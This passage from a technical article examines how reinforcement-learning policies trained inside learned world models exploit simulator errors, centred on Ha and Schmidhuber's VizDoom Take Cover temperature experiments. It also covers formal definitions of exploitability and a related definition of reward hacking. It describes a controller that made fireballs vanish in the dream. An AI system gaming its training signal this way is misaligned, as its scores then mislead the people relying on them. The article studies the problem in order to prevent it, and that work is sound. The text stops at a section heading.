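# Adding noise to learned simulators so that policies cannot exploit their errors, compared with domain randomisation and regularisation

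## How a policy is trained inside a learned simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. The trials usually use the most resources, because robots are slow and break things, and even a video game needs computing time. One way to need fewer real trials is to record a limited amount of experience, train a neural network on it to predict what happens next, and let the program practise against the predictions. Such a network is called a *world model*. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used the term "dream environment" for a world model run as a simulator.

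Every world model is wrong somewhere, and a policy trained hard enough for a high score can end up relying on the errors. Its score in the simulator is then a poor guide to how it will do in reality. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator noisier than the recorded data indicated. Roboticists used domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many randomly varied simulators. A third option is regularisation, which uses penalties and constraints to keep a model from fitting accidental patterns in its data. Which of these helps depends on what is random during training, and when.

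### States, rewards and returns

At each time step $t$, the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, which contains everything that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action* $a_t$ and receives a *reward* $r_t$, which is a number. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ drawn from the *transition distribution* $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. $T$ is a distribution because the same action in the same state can have more than one outcome. In a deterministic environment, one outcome has probability 1.

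A *policy*, written $\pi$ (controller is another word for it), is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Running it once from start to finish gives a *rollout*, and the *return* is the total reward along that rollout. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the expected return of a policy in an environment $\mathcal{M}$ as

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

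where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Many game benchmarks drop the discount and simply add up the points. Training is a search for the policy with the highest $J$.

An agent rarely observes the full state. A single frame of a shooting game shows where a fireball is but not which way it is moving, so a policy usually needs some memory of earlier frames too.

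### Swapping the environment for a model

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, gives the narrow definition of a world model as a learned transition function $\hat{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ together with a reward predictor. If the model also predicts when the episode ends, it can replace the environment completely. The policy supplies an action, the model returns the next state, a reward and a flag for whether the episode is over, and the loop repeats.

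Researchers usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. During fitting, the model predicts one step ahead from recorded states. When a policy trains inside the model, the model has to predict from its own earlier predictions, so an error at step 10 becomes part of the input at step 11.

Training the policy in the learned simulator raises $J_{\hat{\mathcal{M}}}(\pi)$, its return under the model. The goal is a high $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$, its return in the real environment, but no step of the optimisation uses this quantity.

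Dream training still matters because practising on real hardware is slow and often unsafe with a half-trained policy, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. In *WEVO*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with a humanoid robot policy that succeeded in 23.3% of real trials. Further training inside a learned video model raised its success rate to 75.0%.

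### The three parts of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent

Ha and Schmidhuber split their agent into a vision part V, a memory part M and a controller C, and trained them one after another.

V is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a 64 × 64 colour frame (12,288 numbers) into a short latent vector $z$, and its decoder reconstructs the frame from $z$. Training minimises the difference between the original and reconstructed frames, plus a penalty that keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a standard Gaussian. $z$ has 64 coordinates for the Doom task and 32 for the racing task. V learns without any information about the task, so it does not prioritise task-relevant details. In Doom, it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls but got the number of monsters wrong.

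M is a recurrent network, meaning one that carries a hidden state $h_t$ from step to step as a running summary of the past. Given the current $z_t$, the action and $h_t$, it outputs a probability distribution over the next latent vector. For each coordinate $i$ this is a mixture of five Gaussians:

$$p(z_{t+1,i} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_{i,k}\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(z_{t+1,i};\, \mu_{i,k}, \sigma_{i,k}^2\right).$$

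To generate the next step, the program picks one of the five Gaussians at random according to the weights $w$ and then draws a number from it. A temperature setting controls how random these draws are. V encodes each frame with a single Gaussian, but Ha and Schmidhuber use a mixture to predict the next one because games contain either-or events, such as whether or not a monster shoots. A single Gaussian would have to cover both outcomes with one broad distribution, which would put most of its probability on frames that never occur.

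V's encoder outputs a mean and a width for each coordinate of $z$. Ha and Schmidhuber drew a fresh $z$ from the resulting distribution every time they built a training batch, to keep M from overfitting to one particular sample.

C is about as simple as a controller can be:

$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c.$$

The controller C multiplies the latent vector $z$ and the memory by a matrix of weights, and adds a constant $b_c$ only in the racing version. In Doom the input has 64 coordinates from $z$ and 512 from each of M's two memory vectors, so C has 1,088 weights, compared with about 6.1 million parameters in V and M together. Ha and Schmidhuber kept C this small so that they could train it with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation), an evolution strategy that works well up to a few thousand parameters.

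CMA-ES keeps a Gaussian distribution over possible weight settings. In each generation it draws 64 candidates, runs each one for 16 rollouts with different random seeds, and averages the scores to get its fitness. It then shifts and reshapes the Gaussian towards the candidates that did best. The method uses only the final score of each rollout, so it needs no gradient through the simulator and doesn't take into account how a candidate got its score.

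### Take Cover: training in the dream

The experiment most relevant to adding noise uses Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. The agent stands at one end of a room and can move left, move right or stay put, while monsters at the other end shoot fireballs at it. The game has no explicit reward, so the score is the number of frames the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the agent survives more than 750 frames on average over 100 consecutive rollouts.

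This scoring rule is convenient for a world model. M does not have to predict rewards at all, only whether the agent dies in the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber's procedure ran as follows:

1. A policy that acts at random plays 10,000 rollouts in the real game, and the program records its frames and actions.
2. V trains on the recorded frames and then converts all of them into latent vectors.
3. M trains on the resulting sequences to predict the next latent vector and a "done" signal for death.
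4. CMA-ES evolves C for the longest survival time, with M as the only environment.
5. The finished C goes into the real game for 100 test rollouts.

After step 2, the dream does not need pixels. M produces latent vectors, C takes them as input, and the decoder is used only to let people watch. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, Ha and Schmidhuber wrap M in the same programming interface as the real game, so that C can move from one to the other without changes. In the real game, V encodes each incoming frame, and M keeps running to supply $h_t$.

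M outputs a probability that the agent has died, and the dream episode ends if that probability exceeds 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber also tried drawing death at random with the predicted probability, but found the cutoff more stable because death is rare at any single step. With this cutoff, only the next latent vector is sampled randomly in the dream.

C never practised in the real game, and all of M's data came from an agent moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber say this is enough only because the task is simple. In a harder task, a random agent never reaches most of the situations that a skilled one would, so they propose a repeated cycle of collecting data with the current policy, refitting the model and improving the policy. With a single pass, C moves towards situations that are rare or absent in M's training data whenever it acts differently from a random player. In early runs, C found a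 way of moving that stopped the monsters in M's simulation from shooting.

### CarRacing: training in the real environment

In CarRacing, the agent drives a car, viewed from above, around a newly generated track in each trial. It controls steering, acceleration and braking, and earns reward for visiting as many track tiles as possible in the least time. To solve the task, it must average a reward of 900 over 100 consecutive trials, so it can make very few mistakes.

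Ha and Schmidhuber evolved the CarRacing controller in the real environment and used V and M only to supply its inputs, so this result is not a success of dream training, although people sometimes cite it as one. M had no information about reward here, so it could not have served as a full training environment. With both $z_t$ and M's memory, $h_t$, as input, the controller averaged 906 ± 21. Without M's memory it averaged 632 ± 251, and adding a hidden layer raised that only to 788 ± 141. M's memory is therefore useful for driving, but the comparison does not test whether a controller can be safely trained inside M.

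Training the controller with an evolution strategy took 1,800 generations of 1,024 rollouts each (64 × 16), or about 1.8 million drives. That many drives is feasible in a small game but not on a physical car.

### The reality gap

The *reality gap* is the difference between a simulator and the environment where the policy will work. Roboticists coined the term for hand-built physics simulators, and it carries over to learned ones. Aljalbout and colleagues separate it from the *performance gap*, the difference between one policy's return in the simulator and its return in reality. For the dynamics part of the reality gap they write

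$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is some measure of how far apart two distributions are and $\mathcal{M}_r$ is the real environment. The performance gap is $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$.

Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a policy can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the differences. A policy can also transfer badly from a model with a small $G_{\text{dyn}}$. The formula averages over states and actions that come up in the real environment, so the model can still be badly wrong about situations that rarely occur there, and a policy that trains inside the model can steer into them.

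*WEVO* compares a hand-built simulator with a learned one. Chen and colleagues first trained a robot policy on demonstrations from a photorealistic hand-built simulator. Further training with reinforcement learning in that simulator reduced the policy's real-world success from 14 out of 60 trials to 6 out of 60. They consider this consistent with the policy exploiting remaining visual differences between the simulator and reality. The drop is weak evidence on its own because it is small in absolute numbers and comes from one training run per task. Training the same initial policy in the learned video model, which had been adapted with 20 real recordings per task, raised success to 45 out of 60. That difference is far too large to be luck in the test trials, but how much it would vary between training runs is unknown. Reinforcement learning directly on the same recordings reached 29 out of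 60.

A simulator that misjudges every policy's return can also be useful if it ranks the policies correctly. In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this for a world model that predicts touch as well as camera images. Over four manipulation tasks, success rates in the model had an average correlation of 0.602 with success rates on a real robot. The correlation rose to 0.885 after they trained the model further to agree with real task outcomes. A good correlation across ordinary policies would not guarantee the same for policies optimised inside the model, because optimisation favours policies that the model overrates.

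### Two kinds of uncertainty

A world model's prediction of the next state can be uncertain for two reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard names for them. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine how the system behaves, and it vanishes as the data grow without limit.

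Suppose a monster fires in 30% of Take Cover frames of a certain kind. The uncertainty about whether it will fire in any one of these frames is aleatoric, because more recordings would not remove it. If the recordings contain only ten such frames, three of them with shots, a model fitted by maximum likelihood will predict a 30% chance of a shot. It will also predict 30% if they contain ten thousand such frames and three thousand shots. In the first case the true rate could easily be 10% or 60%, while in the second it is known to within about a percentage point. This uncertainty about the rate is epistemic, and the model's output does not show how large it is.

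The reason lies in what the training procedure minimises:

$$-\sum_{n} \log \hat{T}(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, a_n).$$

The sum depends only on how much probability the model gave to the outcomes in the data. It is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the recorded frequencies, and no term widens the prediction when there are few records. Situations with no records add nothing to the sum, so the prediction there is whatever the network extrapolates. Chua and colleagues note that the variance such a network outputs far from its training data takes arbitrary values. It may be huge, or close to zero around an outcome that could never happen.

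The fitted spread can also reflect model error, not just aleatoric uncertainty. If the network is too small or too crude to fit its training data well, minimising this loss widens its Gaussians to cover its prediction errors.

To measure epistemic uncertainty, Chua and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of five networks, each on its own random resample of the data. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so their disagreement indicates how uncertain the model is. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes the same method for models that predict latent vectors. Ha and Schmidhuber's dream used a single M, and all its randomness came from that network's fitted spread.

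## What model exploitation is, and which failures are something else

In Ha and Schmidhuber's early Take Cover runs, the controller found a way to survive in the learned model of the game without dodging fireballs. In some rollouts it moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, certain movements made it vanish. Movement doesn't have these effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber called this an adversarial policy, meaning one that looks good under the learned model but fails in the real environment.

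The search method made such a policy easy to find. CMA-ES uses only the final score, so it rewards a lucky model error as much as skilful dodging. Errors that raise scores therefore accumulate, because candidates whose scores are lowered by errors tend to be discarded. For example, suppose the 64 candidates in a generation are equally good in the real game, and the model misjudges each one's survival time by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 100 frames. The average error over all 64 is close to zero, but the top-scoring candidate is overrated by about 230 frames on average.

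The controller could also read the memory vectors of the simulator, M, and most of its weights multiply those vectors rather than the compressed image. In the dream, M computes the next frame from this memory, which the controller's actions also change. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. In the real game, M's memory does not determine what the monsters do.

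Finally, M was trained on data from random play, so a controller that moves purposefully reaches situations not covered by that data, where M is more likely to be wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber offer these explanations without an experiment that separates them, so how much each one contributes is unknown.

### Where the term comes from

Control engineers had met the same failure by 1996, when Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* studied a simulated cart that had to reach a target quickly while balancing a pole. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points and computed the best plan assuming the model was correct. The plan worked from 12 units away, but from further out the cart crashed because the model's best path ran far outside the region of the data.

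The "exploiting" in Schneider's title refers to the designer's use of the model's uncertainty estimates. His planner averaged over the possible next states, treating the model's error as an independent random draw at each step. From 17 units away, it succeeded where a planner that assumed the model was correct had failed. Its cost was 12,393, which fell to 6,270 by the third trial as new data came in. Schneider acknowledged that the independence assumption is false, since a smooth model that is wrong at one step is usually wrong in a similar way at the next. The same objection applies to any simulator that redraws its noise at every step. Unlike a general increase in randomness, his noise was wide only where the model was uncertain.

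In *PILCO* (2011), Deisenroth and Rasmussen called the problem *model bias*, meaning that planning assumes the learned model resembles reality closely enough. They pointed out that if the model is just one of the many functions that fit a small data set, its predictions away from the data are essentially arbitrary yet fully confident. PILCO used a model whose predictions become more uncertain where data are scarce and, like Schneider, treated this uncertainty as noise that is uncorrelated over time.

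The language of exploitation became common with neural networks. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, found that policy optimisation tends to exploit regions where the model had too little data. They argued that the usual precautions against overfitting are not enough, because they help a model predict well on new states that resemble its training data, while policy optimisation steers towards states that don't. Stopping policy training early, based on scores from held-out starting states, was also insufficient, because the same model computed those scores with the same errors. *Model exploitation* became the standard term only after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues, according to the history in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

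### A definition based on rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives the idea a formal definition. Take a fixed task and a set of policies $\Pi$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Let $T$ be the real game and $T'$ the dream, its learned simulator. Suppose policy $\pi$ dodges fireballs, while policy $\pi'$ makes them vanish in the dream. Then $\pi$ scores higher than $\pi'$ in $T$ but lower in $T'$. This reversal in ranking is called an *inversion*.

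The definition depends on how the model ranks policies, so prediction errors matter only if they change the ranking. A model that underestimates every policy's survival time by 300 frames still ranks the policies correctly, so it is not exploitable. Yet a model can be exploitable even if it is never wrong by more than 10 frames. For example, if two policies really survive for 805 and 800 frames and the model predicts 800 and 808, it ranks the worse policy higher.

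An inversion can occur without anything that looks like cheating. If a model underestimates a good policy's score, training in that model may produce a worse policy whose score it predicts perfectly. Under the definition, a pair of policies also counts as an inversion even if no training method would find the pair.

Skalse and colleagues had defined *reward hacking* in the same way in 2022, with two reward functions instead of two transition models. In practice, a policy that hacks a badly chosen reward keeps collecting that reward in the real environment, whereas a policy that exploits a model loses its score there.

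### Why imperfect models are almost always exploitable

The main result of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that, on any policy set containing an open subset, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models is exploitable. A model is *trivial* if every policy in the set has the same return under it. Two models are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the set identically. A policy set *contains an open subset* if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

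Inverted pairs arise because the return can rise fastest in different directions under different models. This direction is the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's action probabilities. Whenever the gradients under two models do not point in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. For example, if the gradients in two dimensions are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, a small step in the direction $(1, -2)$ raises the first return and lowers the second. A policy slightly forward along that line and one slightly back therefore form an inverted pair.

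The only exception is when the two models' gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so a relationship that holds throughout a small region also holds across the whole space. If the gradients align throughout the open subset, the two models therefore rank all policies identically, which makes them equivalent. This is extremely unlikely for a model learned from data.

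The inversions also occur among policies whose return is close to the best possible, and among nearly deterministic ones, so they are not limited to bad policies that nobody would use.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, though. It treats an inversion of a millionth of a point the same as a catastrophic one, and the proof doesn't show how often a training method reaches the inverted pairs. It also covers only finite state and action spaces, while the states in Ha and Schmidhuber's dream are continuous. Nor does it apply to their controller, because a single layer of weights can express only a small subset of all possible policies. For small or finite policy sets, no simple general rule is known for when exploitation can be avoided.

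### How far ahead a model can be trusted

To separate serious inversions from negligible ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models are *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_{T}(\pi) - J_{T}(\pi') > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') - J_{T'}(\pi) > \varepsilon.$$

This weaker kind of exploitation is avoidable if the two models are close and the task is short. We measure closeness by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to the same event. Let $\delta$ be the largest such distance between the two models' next-state predictions over all states and actions. We measure the task's length by its *effective horizon*, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 steps when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

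If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two models can disagree about one policy's return by at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

In the worst case, the policy earns the full reward at every step under one model, for a total of $h$. Under the other, it has a chance $\delta$ at each step of falling into a state that never pays again. An inversion larger than $\varepsilon$ in both directions requires two such disagreements that add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so it cannot happen if $B \le \varepsilon$. Solving $B = \varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the *safe horizon*:

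$$H = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}} + 1 + \varepsilon\right).$$

If $\varepsilon = 1$, which tolerates inversions worth up to one step of full reward, the formula reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for $\delta = 0.01$ and 6 steps for $\delta = 0.04$. A horizon of 100 steps would need a $\delta$ of about 0.0001 at the model's worst state and action, which is far more accuracy than anyone could expect of a learned model of a video game.

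Beyond the safe horizon, serious exploitation is possible but not certain. In two small exploitable examples with a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gave upper limits of 8.79 and 8.52 on the size of an inversion, while the largest actual inversions were 0.66 and 4.35. The smaller inversion occurred in the example whose models were further apart ($\delta = 0.81$, against 0.64 in the other). A model's distance from reality limits how bad exploitation can get, but it is a poor guide to how bad it is in a particular case.

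### What this means for adding noise

A learned simulator with added noise is still an imperfect model, so noise cannot eliminate exploitation. If the noise also moves the simulator further from reality, it shortens the guaranteed horizon. Raising $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.04 nearly halves that horizon.

Noise can sometimes reduce the distance. If a model is certain of an outcome that never happens, its distance from reality there is 1. Moving 20% of its probability to the true outcome reduces the distance to 0.8. But noise makes the predictions worse where the model was already right, and $\delta$ depends only on the worst case.

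*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes an example that happens to test noise. It compares a three-state model with a copy in which each prediction is 70% the original and 30% a uniform distribution over the states. The noisy copy completely preserves the order of policies that choose the first of two actions with the same probability $\theta$ in every state, even though $\delta = 0.14$.

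The family of policies is very narrow, so this result is less encouraging than it looks. The task also starts in a uniformly random state, so the noise amounts to a 30% chance of a restart at every step. Policies therefore rank in the noisy copy exactly as they would in the original with a discount factor of 0.63 instead of 0.9. This shortens the effective horizon from 10 steps to 2.7 and gives later rewards too little weight. Once a policy can use different probabilities in different states, the two models' gradients are no longer aligned and the theorem applies, so the noise makes an otherwise perfect model exploitable.

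Any benefit from noise must therefore come from which inversions remain, how large they are, and whether the optimiser finds them. For example, noise might spoil a trick that depends on a precise sequence of movements, and leave only minor misrankings among policies that all dodge reasonably well. That would be an improvement even if the number of inversions stayed the same.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) holds that exploitation is concentrated where epistemic uncertainty is high. In its example, an agent in a maze reaches the goal in 3 steps instead of 7 by passing through a wall. The method repairs the model using judgements about which of two imagined rollouts is more physically realistic, and asks for them mainly where an ensemble of models disagrees. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 judgements raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%,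 compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. This supports using disagreement to find model errors, but the evidence about exploitation is indirect, because the maze test measured predictions and uncertainty, not policies trained in the repaired model.

### Compounding error and plain bias

A policy can do well in a model and badly in reality without any exploitation, for example because of *compounding error*. If a model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, about 63% of its 100-step rollouts contain at least one, and every prediction after a mistake starts from a wrong state. This happens even when the policy is fixed. Compounding error becomes exploitation when the errors change which policy ranks highest.

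Compounding error and model exploitation often occur together. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses, and that a fixed simulator fails most often on states the policy visits only after it has changed. *WoVR* (2026), a paper on training robot policies in learned video models, describes how errors accumulate over a rollout and the policy can then exploit them. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) treats the two problems as separate risks and proposes to limit both by keeping imagined rollouts short and the policy close to its pre-trained starting point.

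*Plain bias* is an error that affects all policies in much the same way. If fireballs fly 10% too slowly in the dream, every policy survives longer there, even a random one. The virtual scores are too high, but the best policy in the dream may still be the best in the real game. But if slow fireballs make late dodging look better than early dodging, the bias has changed the ranking of policies. This counts as exploitation under the formal definition, even though no policy has found a trick.

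*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes failures by mechanism. It lists errors in the dynamics separately from a planner's exploitation of unsupported predictions, and suggests checking whether optimisation selects trajectories where uncertainty is high. This is closer to how most researchers use the word "exploitation". The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because improving predictions on ordinary data can correct a bias but may do nothing about an exploit in a part of the model that ordinary data never reach.

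Comparing a policy's scores in the learned simulator and the actual environment during training helps to tell these failures apart. Bias and compounding error usually show up even with a random or untrained policy. A simulator score that rises further above the actual score as training continues is a sign of exploitation.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) made a version of this comparison for a method that plans inside a learned model and replans at every step. On one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that this is due to the short prediction horizon and constant replanning. The result is good evidence that the model did not greatly overestimate the return of the chosen behaviour on that task, but it cannot show whether the model underestimated the return of a better one.

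### When the danger is missing from the model

A different failure appeared when Ha and Schmidhuber set the temperature very low, at 0.1, which made M almost deterministic. The monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because M's samples never jumped to the part of its mixture in which a fireball forms. Policies trained in this dream nearly always survived to the time limit, but they did worse than random play in the real game.

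A missing mode produces virtual and actual scores that look just like those of extreme exploitation, but the cause is different. In the fireball exploit, the model can produce the danger and the controller learns to suppress it. When the mode is missing, the model has no danger to suppress, so almost every policy gets nearly the same score and training receives almost no information about how to dodge. Such a model is close to trivial in the formal sense. A model that gives all policies exactly the same return cannot reverse their order, so by the formal definition it is not exploitable, even though it is useless for training.

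Running a random player in the dream would distinguish the two cases. If the random player also survives to the time limit, the danger is missing from the model. If the random player dies but the trained controller survives in the dream and then fails in the real game, exploitation is the more likely explanation.

The remedies differ too. Sampling from M's fitted distribution brings the fireballs back without any extra noise. If policies trained at the fitted temperature score better in the real environment than those trained at 0.1, the reason may therefore be only that the fireballs have returned. Testing whether added noise blocks exploits requires temperatures above the fitted one.

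## The temperature parameter and the Take Cover experiment

Temperature affects the dream only when the program samples the next latent vector from M's mixture of Gaussians. It doesn't change M's weights, so the same trained network can produce an almost deterministic dream or a chaotic one, depending on the temperature the experimenter sets before evolving the controller. The program never samples from this mixture in the real game, so temperature affects only the controller's training.

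### How the program samples the next frame

Ha and Schmidhuber took the idea from SketchRNN, an earlier network by Ha and Eck that draws sketches by predicting the next pen stroke. For each coordinate $i$ of the latent vector, M outputs five means $\mu_{i,k}$, five standard deviations $\sigma_{i,k}$ and five *logits* $\ell_{i,k}$. The logits are raw scores, which a function called the softmax turns into weights that add up to 1. With the SketchRNN rule, one step of the dream goes like this:

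1. The program divides every logit by the temperature $\tau$ and applies the softmax:
$$w_{i,k}(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\ell_{i,k}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\ell_{i,j}/\tau)}.$$
2. It picks one of the five Gaussians at random, using these new weights.
3. It draws a number from that Gaussian, with the standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt{\tau}$:
$$z_i = \mu_{i,k} + \sqrt{\tau}\,\sigma_{i,k}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$
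4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 separately for each of the 64 coordinates, then passes the finished vector to the controller and back into M.

At $\tau = 1$, the program samples from the distribution that M learned. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the program always picks the Gaussian with the largest weight and returns its mean. As $\tau$ grows, the five weights approach 20% each and the Gaussians keep getting wider.

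The square root follows from the same principle as dividing the logits. Both operations raise a probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale the result to add up to 1. Doing this to a Gaussian multiplies its variance by $\tau$, and so its standard deviation by $\sqrt{\tau}$. Treating the weights and the Gaussians separately is an approximation, because flattening the whole mixture at once would also shift some weight towards the broader Gaussians when $\tau$ is above 1.

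Temperature cannot directly change when a dream episode ends. The episode ends when M's predicted probability of death passes 50%, and applying temperature divides the log-odds of that probability by $\tau$, which never moves it across 50%.

The cutoff affects how the dream behaves at high temperature. Suppose M predicts a 0.1% chance of death in every frame for a stretch of play. Under the cutoff, the agent never dies there. If the program instead sampled death at random from that probability, the agent would last about 1,000 frames on average, and tempering the probability at $\tau = 1.15$ would reduce that to about 400. Playing well would not help. In Ha and Schmidhuber's version, extra noise can kill the agent only through the latent vectors, for example by shifting a fireball into its path. They still report that the agent sometimes dies through sheer bad luck, without explanation.

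### What happens to a rare fireball

Suppose that for one coordinate, M gives a weight of 5% to the component for "a monster has just fired" and 95% to the component for "no shot". After tempering, the first component has probability $1/(1 + 19^{1/\tau})$, where 19 is the ratio of the original weights, 95 to 5.

| Temperature τ | Probability of the fireball component | Average frames between fireballs | Width of each Gaussian, relative to τ = 1 |
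|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 6 × 10¹² | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.28% | 362 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 5.0% | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1.15 | 7.2% | 14 | 1.07 |
| 1.30 | 9.4% | 11 | 1.14 |

Raising $\tau$ from 1.00 to 1.15 widens each Gaussian by only 7%, but it makes the fireball 43% more likely. The relative increase is larger for rarer events, and a component with a weight of 1% would become 81% more likely. These figures also depend on how the remaining weight is spread. If four other components shared the 95% equally, the fireball's probability would rise to 6.1% at $\tau = 1.15$ rather than 7.2%.

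Raising the temperature has two effects. It reweights the components so that rare events become more common, which in Take Cover probably means more shots to dodge. It also widens the Gaussians, so every coordinate varies more around its predicted value at every step. This fits Ha and Schmidhuber's remark that fireballs may follow less predictable paths than in the real game. Because they changed both the weights and the widths with a single number, we can't tell from their scores how much each effect mattered. An experimenter could test this by applying the temperature to the weights alone or the widths alone.

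The example assumes that each component of the mixture corresponds to one kind of event. *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?* (2019) found evidence that, in world models trained on a Doom environment, different components model different random events. It also found that components can act as separate internal models for situations with different rules. If M's components did this too, raising the temperature would also make the dream switch between sets of rules more often than the game does.

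A real fireball would also change several coordinates of the latent vector at once, but the program draws each coordinate independently. If two coordinates must jump in the same frame, and each has a 5% chance of doing so at $\tau = 1$, the fireball appears about once in 400 frames. At $\tau = 1.15$ it appears about once in 190 frames, and at $\tau = 0.5$ about once in 131,000. M can partly compensate for the independent draws, because a jump in one coordinate enters its memory and can change its predictions for the others at the next step. Still, an event that requires several coordinates to jump together is much more sensitive to temperature than the table suggests.

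### The scores at five temperatures

Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers in the learned simulator at five temperatures and tested them over 100 rollouts in the real game. Scores are the number of frames survived, up to a maximum of 2,100, with the standard deviation after the ±.

| Training temperature | Actual score | Virtual score | Virtual minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 193 ± 58 | 2086 ± 140 | 1893 |
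| 0.50 | 196 ± 50 | 2060 ± 277 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 868 ± 511 | 1145 ± 690 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 1092 ± 556 | 918 ± 546 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 753 ± 139 | 732 ± 269 | −21 |
| None (random policy) | 210 ± 108 | – | – |
| None (earlier leader on the public leaderboard) | 820 ± 58 | – | – |

In this table, the actual score rises from 193 to 1092 as the temperature goes up, then falls when the dream becomes too hard. Most of that rise happens by $\tau = 1$, before the simulator becomes any noisier than the data suggest, although people often read the table as steady evidence that noise prevents exploitation.

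Ha and Schmidhuber call the missing fireballs at a temperature of 0.10 mode collapse, a term that usually describes a generative network that has failed to learn part of its data. Here M had learned to generate fireballs, and they were missing only because the sampling temperature was so low. The resulting controller scores 17 frames below random play. That gap is about 1.4 standard errors if the random score also comes from 100 rollouts, so it is safer to describe the controller as "no better than random" than as "worse".

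Ha and Schmidhuber give the missing-fireball explanation only for a temperature of 0.10, but it probably holds for 0.50 as well, because the virtual scores at the two temperatures are almost the same, and so are the actual scores. The simple example with one coordinate gives about six fireballs in a full-length rollout at 0.50, but if a fireball needs two coordinates to jump together, only about 1.6% of full-length rollouts in the dream would contain one, which would fit the explanation. Running a random player in the dream at 0.50 would show whether fireballs are missing there too.

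The controller trained at $\tau = 1$ is therefore the proper baseline for judging added noise. It scored 868 frames, above the 750 that count as solving the task and similar to the earlier leader's 820, so dream training worked here without extra noise.

This controller still survived 1,145 frames in the dream, about a third longer than in the real game. It could have been exploiting the dream's errors, or the dream could have been too easy for every policy. The controller trained at 1.15 did better in the real game than in the dream. This alone doesn't show that noise removed any exploits, since a harder dream lowers a controller's virtual score whether or not it exploits errors. At 1.30, the highest of the five temperatures, the virtual and actual scores differed by only 21 frames. That does not prove this dream was the most accurate simulator, because the added difficulty may have offset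 errors that favour the agent.

Only the actual scores can be compared directly between temperatures, because each virtual score comes from a different simulator. A further test would be to run the controller evolved at 1.00 in the dream at 1.15. If it relied on fragile tricks, its score should fall much further than that of an ordinary dodging policy. Counting the fireballs that vanish in front of each controller would be more direct. Ha and Schmidhuber report neither test, so their claim that a higher temperature makes exploits harder to find rests on survival times.

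### Is the gain from 1.00 to 1.15 real?

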